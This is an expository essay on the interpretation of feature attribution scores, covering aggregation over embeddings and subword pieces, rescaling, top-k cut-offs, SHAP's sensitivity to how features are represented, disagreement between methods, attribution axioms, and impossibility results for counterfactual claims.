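A token's embedding often has several hundred dimensions, so gradient-based methods start with several hundred scores per token. The reader usually sees a sentence with a few words in colour. To produce that picture, software has to combine, rescale and discard scores, and each step can change the claim the picture seems to support.

### From embedding dimensions to tokens

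Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, and a method gives word A the contributions (0.9, −0.8) and word B the contributions (0.3, 0.2). Summing gives A 0.1 and B 0.5, so B ranks first. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, ranks A first:

$$\text{A: } \sqrt{0.9^2 + (-0.8)^2} \approx 1.20 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.36$$

The sum measures a word's net contribution. The two dimensions of A almost cancel, so the word barely changes the output. The norm measures the size of the contributions regardless of sign, so it would also give 1.20 to (−0.9, 0.8), which has the opposite net effect. The norm also does not preserve completeness. If these are Integrated Gradients scores and the sentence has no other words, the output changed by 0.6. The two sums add up to 0.6, but the two norms add up to 1.56.

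*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) notes that single embedding dimensions are not interpretable, which is why people want one number per word. It lists three common ways to reduce a gradient to one number: the norm, the sum, and the dot product with the embedding, which multiplies each derivative by the matching embedding value and adds the results. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for language models, also ends with a dot product.

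If single dimensions mean nothing, a score shouldn't depend on how we draw the axes, which is also a reason to prefer some reductions to others. Suppose A's contributions come from multiplying the derivatives (0.9, −0.8) by the embedding (1, 1), and B's from multiplying (0.15, 0.1) by (2, 2). Suppose we then rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that both embeddings lie along the first axis, and adjust the network's first layer so that every output stays the same. The contributions become (0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The sums haven't changed, but the norms are now 0.1 and 0.5, so B ranks first under both. For raw derivatives, the sum depends on the axes but the norm doesn't. That norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves in any direction.

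Experiments support only part of this reasoning. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and online comments so that the tokens determined the correct label. Models trained on the altered data scored close to 100% on a test that could be solved only by using these tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the researchers knew which tokens mattered. For BERT, a pretrained language model, ranking tokens by the norm of the gradient identified the planted tokens with a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 across nine datasets. Precision was only between 0.34 and 0.46 with the mean of the same gradient, which ranks tokens exactly as the sum does.

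The norm isn't always the better choice. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, the norm's precision was only about 0.5 on most of the datasets, and the mean did slightly better on toxic comments. The dot product found single planted tokens perfectly in the LSTM but did badly on BERT, even though it doesn't depend on the axes. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the gradient norm gives the token "eastwood" the highest score and the dot product gives it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the model relies on names could cite either score as evidence.

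*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) tests whether matching words in translations of the same sentence get similar scores. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, in English and four other languages. When Zaman and Belinkov multiplied gradients by embeddings and averaged over the dimensions, the average rank correlation between languages was 0.06. When they took the norm instead of averaging, it was 0.72. For a method that takes absolute values before averaging, the mean and the norm both gave 0.57, which suggests that cancelling signs caused most of the difference. The correlation mainly shows that scores are stable across languages. Zaman and Belinkov treat it as a measure of faithfulness, but a score can be stable without reflecting what decided the prediction.

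### From tokens to words

Language models usually keep common words whole and split rarer words and names into pieces. *DePass* (2025) gives the example of "Catalonia", which becomes "Catal" and "onia", and notes that scores may disperse over the pieces. Since people read words, the software has to merge the pieces' scores into one score per word.

Suppose one word is split into three pieces that score 0.2 each, and another word is a single token that scores 0.4. Summing the pieces gives the first word 0.6 and ranks it above the second, while taking their mean or maximum gives it 0.2 and ranks it below. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) uses the sum. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum so that comparisons between methods don't depend on how words are split.

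Summing the scores of a word's pieces preserves completeness, so it suits claims about how much of the output a word accounts for. But if every score is positive, the sum favours words with many pieces. When many names are highlighted, this may partly reflect how the software splits text, not just how much the model relies on names. Taking the maximum removes this advantage, but it understates words whose influence is spread evenly over their pieces.

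Neither the sum nor the maximum of the pieces' scores gives the effect of deleting the whole word. If any one piece of a name is enough to produce the model's prediction, deleting a single piece changes nothing, so every piece has an occlusion score of zero. The sum and the maximum are then also zero, although deleting the entire name might reverse the prediction. Supporting a claim about the word requires removing all its pieces together.

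### Signs, scales and shares

Wang and Atanasova use attribution to find words that a model left out when it explained its own answer. They take the absolute value of every score because a strong negative influence is also important, and because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel when summed across the pieces of a word and the tokens of the answer. This makes sense if you want to know which words had any influence, but it removes the difference between evidence for an answer and evidence against it. The order of operations also matters, since scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give 1 if you take absolute values before adding and 0 if you add first.

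The five SHAP scores from the film review show what common kinds of rescaling do. For simplicity, the table treats the five scored words as the whole sentence.

| Word | Raw score | Absolute value, divided by the highest | Lowest set to 0, highest to 1 | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorable | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 34% |
| great | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 26% |
| for | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1% |
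| one-liners | −0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 10% |
| shaky | −0.39 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 28% |

If we take absolute values, "shaky" ranks second, and anyone who sees it highlighted beside the label "positive" could think it supported the prediction. If we instead rescale the signed scores to run from 0 to 1, "shaky" drops to 0, as if it had no influence, and "for" rises to 0.43.

A normalised score of 1.00 means only that no other word in the sentence scored higher. If the highest raw score in another review is 0.03, that word also gets 1.00 and the darkest colour, although its raw score is a sixteenth of that of "memorable". Every sentence has a darkest word, even if no single word had much effect. Normalised scores are fine for comparing words within a sentence, but they can't show that two words in different sentences mattered equally. *DePass* also reports the raw scores, which add up to the output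 logit, so that readers can still compare amounts.

In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) rescaled the scores in each sentence so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1, then measured how much the same word's score varied between sentences. They found large variation and concluded that a word's significance depends strongly on its context. That is quite plausible, but the rescaling alone would produce some variation. For example, if the lowest score is 0 in two sentences, a word with a raw score of 0.4 in both gets 1.0 where it is the highest and 0.5 where the highest is 0.8.

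Another of their tests doesn't have this problem, because it uses only how words rank by score within a sentence. When they removed the lowest-scoring 30% of tokens from pairs of sentences, the accuracy of a model that detects paraphrases fell by 2.5 percentage points. It fell by 15.1 points when they removed the same number of tokens at random.

Shares of the total are easy to understand, but they depend on everything else in the input. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, studied how language models translate pronouns such as "it", whose gender in German or French depends on an earlier noun. They define the attribution percentage of a group of tokens as the sum of the group's scores divided by the sum of all scores in the input. The scores can't be negative, which is necessary because signed scores can give shares above 100%. The signed scores in the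 table total 0.30, so "memorable" would have a share of 160%.

Of the five models Mohammed and Niculae analysed in this way, the two best translators had the lowest percentages for the relevant noun. They take this as a sign that translation models need training to focus on the relevant context. But a noun's percentage also depends on the total score. A noun with a score of 2 has a share of 10% if the total is 20, but only 5% if a longer prompt raises the total to 40. Their other experiment shows that a noun with a low share can still affect the translation. When they replaced the noun with one of a different gender, the accuracy of EuroLLM-9B-Inst, one of the two best translators, fell from 29.6% to 21.8% on German pronouns and from 36.7% to 25.4% on French ones.

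The usual tests of faithfulness can't show whether the sizes of scores are meaningful. Zhou and Shah point out that all six metrics they examine use only the ranking of the features. If we changed the score of "memorable" from 0.48 to 48, every metric would give the same result. Good results on these tests therefore give some support for the order of a method's highlighted words, but none for the depth of their colours.

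### Choosing a cut-off

Many displays and analyses keep only the top $k$ words, but $k$ has no standard value. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) lists earlier work that kept 1 or 2 words, 5, 10, a tenth of the input, or a quarter of the average input length. A word just below the cutoff looks the same as a word with a score of zero, so a reader may conclude that the model ignored it.

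Kamp and colleagues prefer a cut-off that adapts to each input. They select tokens that score higher than both neighbours and exceed a threshold, but researchers still have to choose the threshold. On sentence pairs averaging 24 tokens, they selected 7.3 tokens using Integrated Gradients scores when the threshold was the mean of all scores, and 3.5 when it was the mean of the positive scores. Raising the threshold to one standard deviation above the mean of all scores reduced the selection to 2.7. Researchers could therefore use the same scores to claim that a model bases its decision on two or three words, or on seven.

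Attribution methods agreed more on spans, which are short phrases such as "the ships", than on individual words. In two-word phrases made of an article and a noun, the plain gradient nearly always selected the noun, but the gradient multiplied by the input selected the article about half the time. In those cases, the two methods disagreed on the word but agreed on the phrase. Across six methods, average agreement between pairs rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for spans, where 0.5 is the minimum.

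Part of that rise is due to chance, since it is easier to pick the same phrase than the same word. When the researchers shuffled each method's scores at random, the shuffled and original versions agreed on spans at 0.64 to 0.69. Spans also support a weaker claim, that the model relied on a phrase. That may be enough for locating the evidence, but in "not good" it matters which word the model relied on.

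In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) describe their whole pipeline unusually clearly, so readers can check a claim against the processing behind it. They asked Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model, to label English sentences as gendered or neutral and then translate them accordingly. For each prompt token, they took the absolute value of the dot product of gradient and embedding, and divided it by the highest score. They then counted how often tokens from each part of the prompt, such as the instructions, the examples or the source sentence, were among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

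When the model chose a label, the instructions dominated the top ten, and the source sentence rarely appeared there if it was neutral. Savoldi and colleagues conclude that the model, despite being accurate, "does not use" the source. That can't be literally true, because only the source sentence indicates which label is right. The prompt contains the same kinds of instructions and examples whether the right label is "gendered" or "neutral", so a model that ignored the source could not be so accurate.

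The researchers explain the result better than this wording does. They suggest the model checks for cues such as "he" or "her" and labels a sentence neutral if it finds none. The absence of a cue can then decide the label, but a missing word has no token to highlight. Counting the top ten also gives longer parts of the prompt more chances to appear. The researchers report average scores for each part too, which reduces the problem with length but not the one with missing cues.

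The translation comparison leaves out the source tokens because they always had the strongest scores and would have hidden differences between the other parts of the input. This choice is reasonable and openly stated, but a reader who sees only the chart could believe that the examples and guidelines drive the translation more than the sentence being translated.

### When the same feature takes another form

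Tabular data has no embeddings or word pieces to merge, but someone still has to decide what counts as a feature. Age, for example, can be recorded as a number of years or as one of several bands. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how this choice affects SHAP scores in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They applied XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to US survey data from Virginia. The data covered 46,144 people for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 and 25,524 for predicting whether someone has public health insurance.

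One set of experiments put age into bands and trained a new model each time. On the income data, the rank of age among the features shifted by up to 20 places for some people, and where age was originally the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Shifts of 20 places are possible because each category of a feature such as race counts as a separate feature. A model that receives only a few broad bands has less information about age, so it may really depend on age less, and these results don't necessarily show a fault in SHAP.

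The other experiments are harder to dismiss, because the model stayed the same and only the data given to SHAP changed. For one person in the income data, age in years ranked first with a score of 0.99. Dividing ages into 12 bands of equal width and replacing each age with the median age of its band lowered the score to 0.37 and moved age to fifth place.

Hwang and colleagues explain the effect with an imaginary loan applicant aged 30. If most applicants are older, 30 is an unusual value and can receive a large score. The same applicant is also "under 50", but so are most of the others, so that description receives a small score. Both scores can be correct, but they are based on comparisons with different alternatives. Saying that age was decisive, or that it hardly mattered, is therefore incomplete without stating what being 30 is compared with.

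A company could exploit this. The researchers searched automatically for band boundaries that made age look as unimportant as possible, while requiring that the scores still add up to the original prediction for at least as many people as with equal-width bands. The search usually pushed age further down the ranking than equal-width bands did, and the scores still matched the prediction for at least 88% of people. In the insurance task, merging the race categories into two, one for White and Black people and one for everyone else, was enough to bring the importance of race close to zero, while the scores matched the prediction for 98% of people. Comparing the scores with the prediction checks only their total, so it can't detect credit that has moved from race to other features.

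Splitting a feature into categories also brings back the merging problem. If a table has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", SHAP can assign credit for the same fact to both columns or to only one. Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of all of a feature's columns, as Wang and Atanasova do with the pieces of a word.

The evidence shows that a low rank for age or race doesn't prove that a model isn't relying on them. It comes from two datasets and one type of classifier, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover how a company prepared its data. In the audit they imagine, the auditor receives the model and data the company has already processed, so the auditor can't tell where age would have ranked if it had been left in years.

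## Why is the step from score to claim so often left unstated?

An auditor can ask a company how it grouped its customers' ages, but it is harder to find out what a score for age lets anyone conclude about the model, because the researchers who proposed the method often never explained this. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) call this omission one of the main drawbacks of research on explanations in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*.

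### Scores as statistics

A mean turns a long list of incomes into one number. Bordt and colleagues argue that an attribution method does the same kind of thing to a model, which is also too large to take in whole, since it has an output for every possible input. They define a statistic of a function as any rule

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

that takes a model $f$, a distribution of data $\mathcal{D}$ and an input $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. SHAP, LIME and the gradient all fit this definition. So do a model's error rate and the usual measures of fairness, which people rarely call explanations. Whether a statistic helps anyone understand the model is a further matter, and researchers have to establish it separately.

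In their terms, a statistic "has an interpretation" if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. The error rate meets this definition because a low rate means the model will probably be right about the next case. Counterfactual explanations, which give the closest input with a different output, also meet it because they show what would have to change. Their limits are equally clear, since the change that gets one applicant a loan may not work for another.

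An everyday idea isn't a mathematical object, so nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures it. Bordt and colleagues take from philosophy two kinds of argument that come close to proof. One is convergence, where different attempts to define an idea agree. In the 1930s, logicians tried to define which functions a person or machine could compute by following rules. Turing machines, Church's lambda calculus and the general recursive functions looked different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, which is good evidence that there was a single idea to capture. The other kind of argument is derivation, where you list the properties any acceptable formula must have and prove that only one formula has them all. Cox's theorem does this for degrees of belief, showing that anyone who accepts its assumptions has to accept the rules of probability.

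Attribution methods are all meant to identify which features are important for a prediction, but they give very different answers, so they can't all be formalising the same concept. Bordt and colleagues call this "divergence".

They compare the situation with that of the p-value, which confuses people even though it has a valid interpretation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten. A fair coin does at least that well only 1.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.011. Many people would conclude that the coin has a 1.1% chance of being fair. But if only one coin in a thousand is biased, and biased coins land heads 90% of the time, the chance that this coin is fair is still about 96%. A statistics teacher can correct the mistake by returning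 to the definition of a p-value. A Shapley value also has a formula, but there is no agreement on which question it can be used to answer, so it is harder to correct someone who reads it as a measure of how much the model depends on a word.

### How much do the methods disagree?

Much of the evidence for divergence comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, not that the numbers differed. All but one said that scores from different methods aren't comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of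 a linear formula and SHAP returns Shapley values. Yet one participant insisted that the explanations "should agree on what are the most important features". The participants knew that the scores measure different things, but many still expected the same claims to follow from them.

The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. One model was a neural network trained to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Another model sorted news articles by topic. The researchers compared the 11 highest-scoring words from each method, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists.

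That last figure is not as bad as it sounds, because matching ranks exactly is a strict test. Two random rankings of 44 words would agree on only about 2% of places. The gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top 11 words regardless of rank, compared with 25% expected by chance. This more lenient measure is not very informative on COMPAS, since any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three.

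Agreement also varied with the size of the features. On images, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP, was 0.90 when the features were whole regions. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to how they fill in absent features and how they treat interactions between features. In its example, one feature enters the model only through the term $2x_4$. Filling in absent features independently gives this feature a purely linear score, but filling them in conditionally on the features present adds a nonlinear amount, because the feature is correlated with another. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out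 that scores also vary within a single method when its settings change, and that methods that agree can all be wrong.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a value function, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. Otherwise, the methods compute different quantities and should be expected to disagree. In the OR model, for example, an occlusion score of 0 and a Shapley value of ½ are both correct for "great".

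Divergence therefore shows only that the methods don't all share a single concept of importance. Each method could still have its own interpretation. Occlusion has a clear one, since it measures what happens when one word alone is removed. It is much less obvious which everyday question Shapley values answer by averaging over all orders.

Attribution scores can also differ between models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared pairs of such models across 20 datasets, and 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of their top three features. For some people in its census data, sex was in the top three for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so a fairness audit would flag only the logistic regression. Here both sets of scores may be right, because the models themselves differ.

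*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree about them. People wouldn't have to choose between conflicting rankings, but they would still not know what the agreed ranking means.

### What the names suggest

People easily overlook that attribution scores may not show what a model uses, partly because the names for these scores seem to imply that they do. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the methods as assigning "relevance or contribution scores", and other common names are "importance" and "saliency".

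Even critics of attribution methods leave this step unstated. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) define an attribution method as any mapping from an input and a model to a list of numbers, one per feature. They then add that "intuitively" a feature is important if its number is far above zero. Nothing in the definition supports this, since a rule that gives every feature of every model a score of 1,000 would also count as an attribution method.

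The word "explanation" causes similar trouble. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) call it a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's name for a word that holds several meanings. They observe that researchers and users move between its technical and everyday senses, so a method can fit the technical definition without giving people the explanation they wanted.

### Do axioms supply a meaning?

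Lundberg and Lee's theorem seems to give Shapley values the same kind of derivation that Cox gave probability. Practitioners take such results seriously. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, one participant called Integrated Gradients "more rigorous" than SmoothGrad because of its paper and axioms.

But deriving a formula from a set of properties gives it meaning only if those properties belong to the idea the formula is supposed to capture. Shapley's properties belong to the idea of dividing a payoff. If "important" means that the model needs the word, the right scores are the occlusion scores, which are 0 for each word in the OR model and 1 for each word in the AND model. Neither pair adds up to the change in output, so anyone who cares about necessity has to reject completeness, and a theorem that assumes completeness can't justify their scores.

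The axioms also fix less than they appear to. Taimeskhanov and Garreau examine three: completeness, sensitivity (a feature that never affects the output gets zero) and linearity (if you add two models together, you add their scores). For a linear model, these settle everything, and each feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline. For other smooth models, the scores are

$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R)$$

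The first term is the gradient at a chosen point $x_0$, multiplied feature by feature by the distance from the baseline. $R$ is the model minus its linear approximation at $x_0$. If small changes to a model can change its scores only by a limited amount, the size of the second term has an upper limit that grows with the model's curvature.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive because they bring every method closer to the gradient multiplied by the input, and perhaps to its faults as well. That is right for nearly linear models, but for strongly curved models the same axioms allow many different scores. In the AND model, they allow (½, ½), but also (0, 1) and (1, 0), which you get by always adding the two words in the same order. Ruling out the last two requires a further axiom, that interchangeable words get equal scores.

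Small changes to the axioms can produce contradictions. Suppose the scores had to add up to the output itself, with no baseline. A model that always outputs 5 ignores every feature, so every score must be 0, but the scores must also add up to 5. Or suppose a feature had to get zero whenever small changes to it don't affect the output. If a model outputs 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, every feature would get zero for an input well above the threshold, but the scores must add up to 1 when the baseline is below it. Many people would accept this second requirement as part of what importance means, so the everyday idea of importance may be too loose for any derivation to capture fully.

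Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build scores from simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 everywhere else. The designer chooses the scores for these box models, and under mild conditions they determine the scores for all continuous models. In their simplest version with two features, a feature's score is the average output when it keeps its value and the other feature ranges evenly from 0 to 1. This gives "great" a score of 1 in the OR model and ½ in the AND model, so it distinguishes two models with the same Shapley values. But other choices of box scores give different results, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. The framework is useful because it makes the designer's choice of meaning explicit, but someone still has to defend that choice.

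### Purposes, criteria and benchmarks

If neither the name nor the axioms settle what a score is for, the paper that introduces it could explain this. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) complain that many papers don't. They describe a typical paper as opening with the claims that models are black boxes and that people need explanations for trust or debugging. It then presents a formalism, pictures that look just as you would expect, and an arbitrary new benchmark on which the method beats its rivals.

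They also give an example of why the purpose matters. A counterfactual explanation for someone who wants a better decision next time should leave out age, because nobody can change their age. If the same person wants to contest the decision as discriminatory, age may be exactly what they need to know about.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a related gap in research on language. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to the model. They report that most papers don't specify whether they aim for plausibility or faithfulness, and that some, including Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper, conflate the two. They warn that a judge could see a plausible explanation of a defendant's risk score and mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

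These criticisms seem right, but neither paper measures how often the problem occurs. Freiesleben and König deliberately name no offenders, and Bordt and colleagues only invite readers to check almost any recent paper for themselves.

Benchmarks give researchers little reason to state the step from score to claim, because a method can win without anyone saying what its scores mean. Freiesleben and König argue that benchmarks without a ground truth become advertising space, since researchers judge rival methods by the property their own method optimises. Researchers also have many metrics to choose from. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several for tabular data and notes that having so many leaves users unsure how to proceed.

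A good result can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would help them spot errors, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

Bordt and colleagues think that benchmarks generally can't supply interpretations. Statisticians know what the mean and the median are good for, and it would be absurd to settle that by testing which performs better on a collection of distributions. It would be equally absurd to use a leaderboard to define "important". But a benchmark can help when it tests the claim people want to make. If a method's designers say that its scores pick out the words whose deletion lowers the output most, a deletion test measures exactly that.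 Freiesleben and König similarly recommend deriving the benchmark from the purpose of the explanation.

### Heat maps and refutation

Many people see attribution scores in heat maps, which colour the parts of an image or text by score. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that a vivid picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it reflects the model. If a map of a cat photo highlights the ears, people readily conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

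Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues showing that such a map may depend very little on the network. Many methods produced nearly identical maps after the researchers reset all the network's parameters or trained it on shuffled labels. In many cases the maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the network. People find outlines meaningful, so the maps looked right regardless of what the network had learned.

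According to Leavitt and Morcos, the underlying fault is a lack of falsifiable hypotheses, which are claims that some possible result would prove wrong. Their example is the claim that neurons responding to particular features, such as curves, are the "foundation" of a network. Nobody can test this claim, because it's unclear what would count against it. But you can test whether the neurons are necessary for the network's accuracy by disabling them and seeing whether accuracy falls. A stronger version of this hypothesis would also predict how large the fall will be and include a rival hypothesis.

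Replacing "important" with "necessary" also makes claims about words easier to test. The claim that "memorable" was necessary for the positive verdict on the film review fails if the verdict stays positive without the word, whereas it is hard to think of a result that would refute the claim that the word was important.

Jacovi and Goldberg are less dismissive of heat maps. They treat a map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more, and they point out that researchers can test these claims by deleting the highlighted words. But nobody has to accept the result. If deleting "great" from the OR review changes nothing, a defender of Shapley values can reply that the score is only a share of credit. That is correct, but the same reply could also be used to dismiss any deletion test of whether a word is "important". Jacovi and Goldberg also note that this use of heat maps assumes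 that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false of both the OR model and the AND model.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) agree in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that heat maps may help researchers build intuitions without producing claims that anyone could confirm or refute. They think methods that intervene on a model's internal parts come closer to producing such claims, although many of those methods still fall short.

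### Is it reasonable to leave the step informal?

Someone debugging a model may need only a lead, not a precise claim. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, a high score for "Posting" was reason enough to check the training data, whether the word was necessary for the prediction, sufficient for it or neither. Leavitt and Morcos accept using a method to suggest hypotheses that other methods then test. Gilpin and colleagues note that engineers can work with partial explanations because they can run experiments. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

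This defence works if someone follows up the lead, but not if they report it as a finding. Lee and colleagues argue that debugging itself needs falsifiable claims, because reliably repairing a fault requires knowing its cause and what would count as success or failure. The defence also doesn't help when no lead appears. Bordt and colleagues list the assumption that explanations reliably reveal spurious correlations as a common misinterpretation. A developer who sees no suspicious words in the scores therefore can't conclude that the model has learned no spurious correlations.

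Another defence is that explanations of models should resemble the ones people give for their own behaviour. We understand someone well enough when they say "I didn't buy it because of the price", even though they haven't defined "because". Bordt and colleagues regard this as the main alternative to their view, influential though rarely explicit, and reply that the similarity is superficial. One difference is that you can ask the person whether they would have bought it at half the price, but you can't ask a heat map a follow-up question.

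People also have low standards for explanations. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by Langer that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. People also often give good reasons for a decision instead of their actual ones, according to Freiesleben and König, who don't think we should accept the same from software. The comparison with human explanation shows that everyday questions are the right place to start, and Bordt and colleagues agree, but it doesn't show that a score answers any of them.

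Experts might also leave the step unstated because they already interpret the scores the same way. Bordt and colleagues think that most explanations will mainly help people with training. But Krishna and colleagues found little sign of a shared interpretation. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and about another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data.

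Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested using a metric. The paper's 86% figure for responses with arbitrary rules or no solution therefore represents only 12 people, but even this small group had no common practice.

When nobody writes down how they read the scores, a misreading can also go unnoticed. In the interviews, the data scientists reportedly said that Shapley values add up to the probability of the predicted class. That leaves out the baseline, which is the model's average output. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 and the baseline is 0.6, the Shapley values add up to only 0.3.

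## Can a score show what the model would do if the input changed?

Forgetting the baseline is a more serious mistake when people use a score to guess how the model would treat a different input. A rejected loan applicant who sees a negative score for income will probably expect a higher income to help. A doctor who sees a score near zero for a patient's weight may expect the same risk estimate at any weight. Both people are guessing about the model's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would output if the input changed in a stated way.

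### A model with one feature

Let the model be $f(x) = x^2$, and let the baseline inputs range evenly from −1 to 1. A single feature can join in only one order, so its Shapley value is the output minus the average output:

$$\phi(x) = x^2 - \tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1} t^2\,dt = x^2 - \tfrac13$$

At $x = -0.9$ the score is $0.81 - 0.33$, or about +0.48, but raising $x$ to −0.8 lowers the output from 0.81 to 0.64. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising $x$ would raise the output. At $x = 0.577$ the score is 0, but $x$ still affects the output. The slope there is $2x \approx 1.15$, and raising $x$ by 0.1 takes the output from 0.33 to 0.46.

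The score and the slope have opposite signs not just at these two points but whenever $x$ lies between −1 and −0.577 or between 0 and 0.577. That is exactly half of the range, so the sign of the score predicts the direction of change no better than chance.

The sign of a Shapley value can also flip when the population changes but the model and the person stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person whose second feature is 4. The slope for that feature is −8, so a small increase lowers the output. If the feature ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in the data, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the Shapley value is $13 - 16 = -3$. If it ranges evenly from 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is $28 - 16 = 12$. Someone who used the sign to decide how to increase the output would lower the feature in the first population and raise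 it in the second, even though raising it lowers the output in both.

All of these scores are correct. They compare the output with outputs elsewhere in the data, but the person wants to know what happens close to their own values.

### Two models with the same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, no way of reading the scores avoids the problem that the parabola illustrates.

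A claim about the model can be treated as a hypothesis to test. A person sees the scores for one input and must accept or reject a claim such as "raising this feature slightly would raise the output". They may use any rule to decide from the scores, including a random one. Sensitivity is the probability of accepting the claim when it is true, and specificity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Each is the lowest such probability across the models the person considers possible. A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, while always accepting has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores, so a useful rule needs a higher sum.

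The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, the score of a feature is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that score. With only one feature there is nothing else to share the credit with, so for a model $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$ every such method must give

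$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \text{average of } f_j \text{ over the baseline}$$

Only the value of $f_j$ at one point and its average enter this formula. It is easy to change the slope without changing either. Take the baseline from −1 to 1 again, the input $x = 0.5$, and two models. One is the straight line $f(x) = x$. The other, $g$, follows the same line except for a kink around the input:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x - 0.6 & \text{from } 0.3 \text{ to } 0.4\\ 1 - x & \text{from } 0.4 \text{ to } 0.6\\ 3x - 1.4 & \text{from } 0.6 \text{ to } 0.7\\ x & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

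Both models output 0.5 at the input. Both have an average of 0, because the part of the kink above the line has the same area as the part below it, so both scores are 0.5. But if $x$ rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the output of $f$ rises to 0.55 and the output of $g$ falls to 0.45. The claim that a slight increase would raise the output is therefore true only of $f$.

A decision rule that looks only at scores receives the same number from both models, so it must accept the claim with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity can't be higher than $p$, because of $f$, and its specificity can't be higher than $1 - p$, because of $g$. So

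$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le p + (1 - p) = 1$$

which is no better than guessing.

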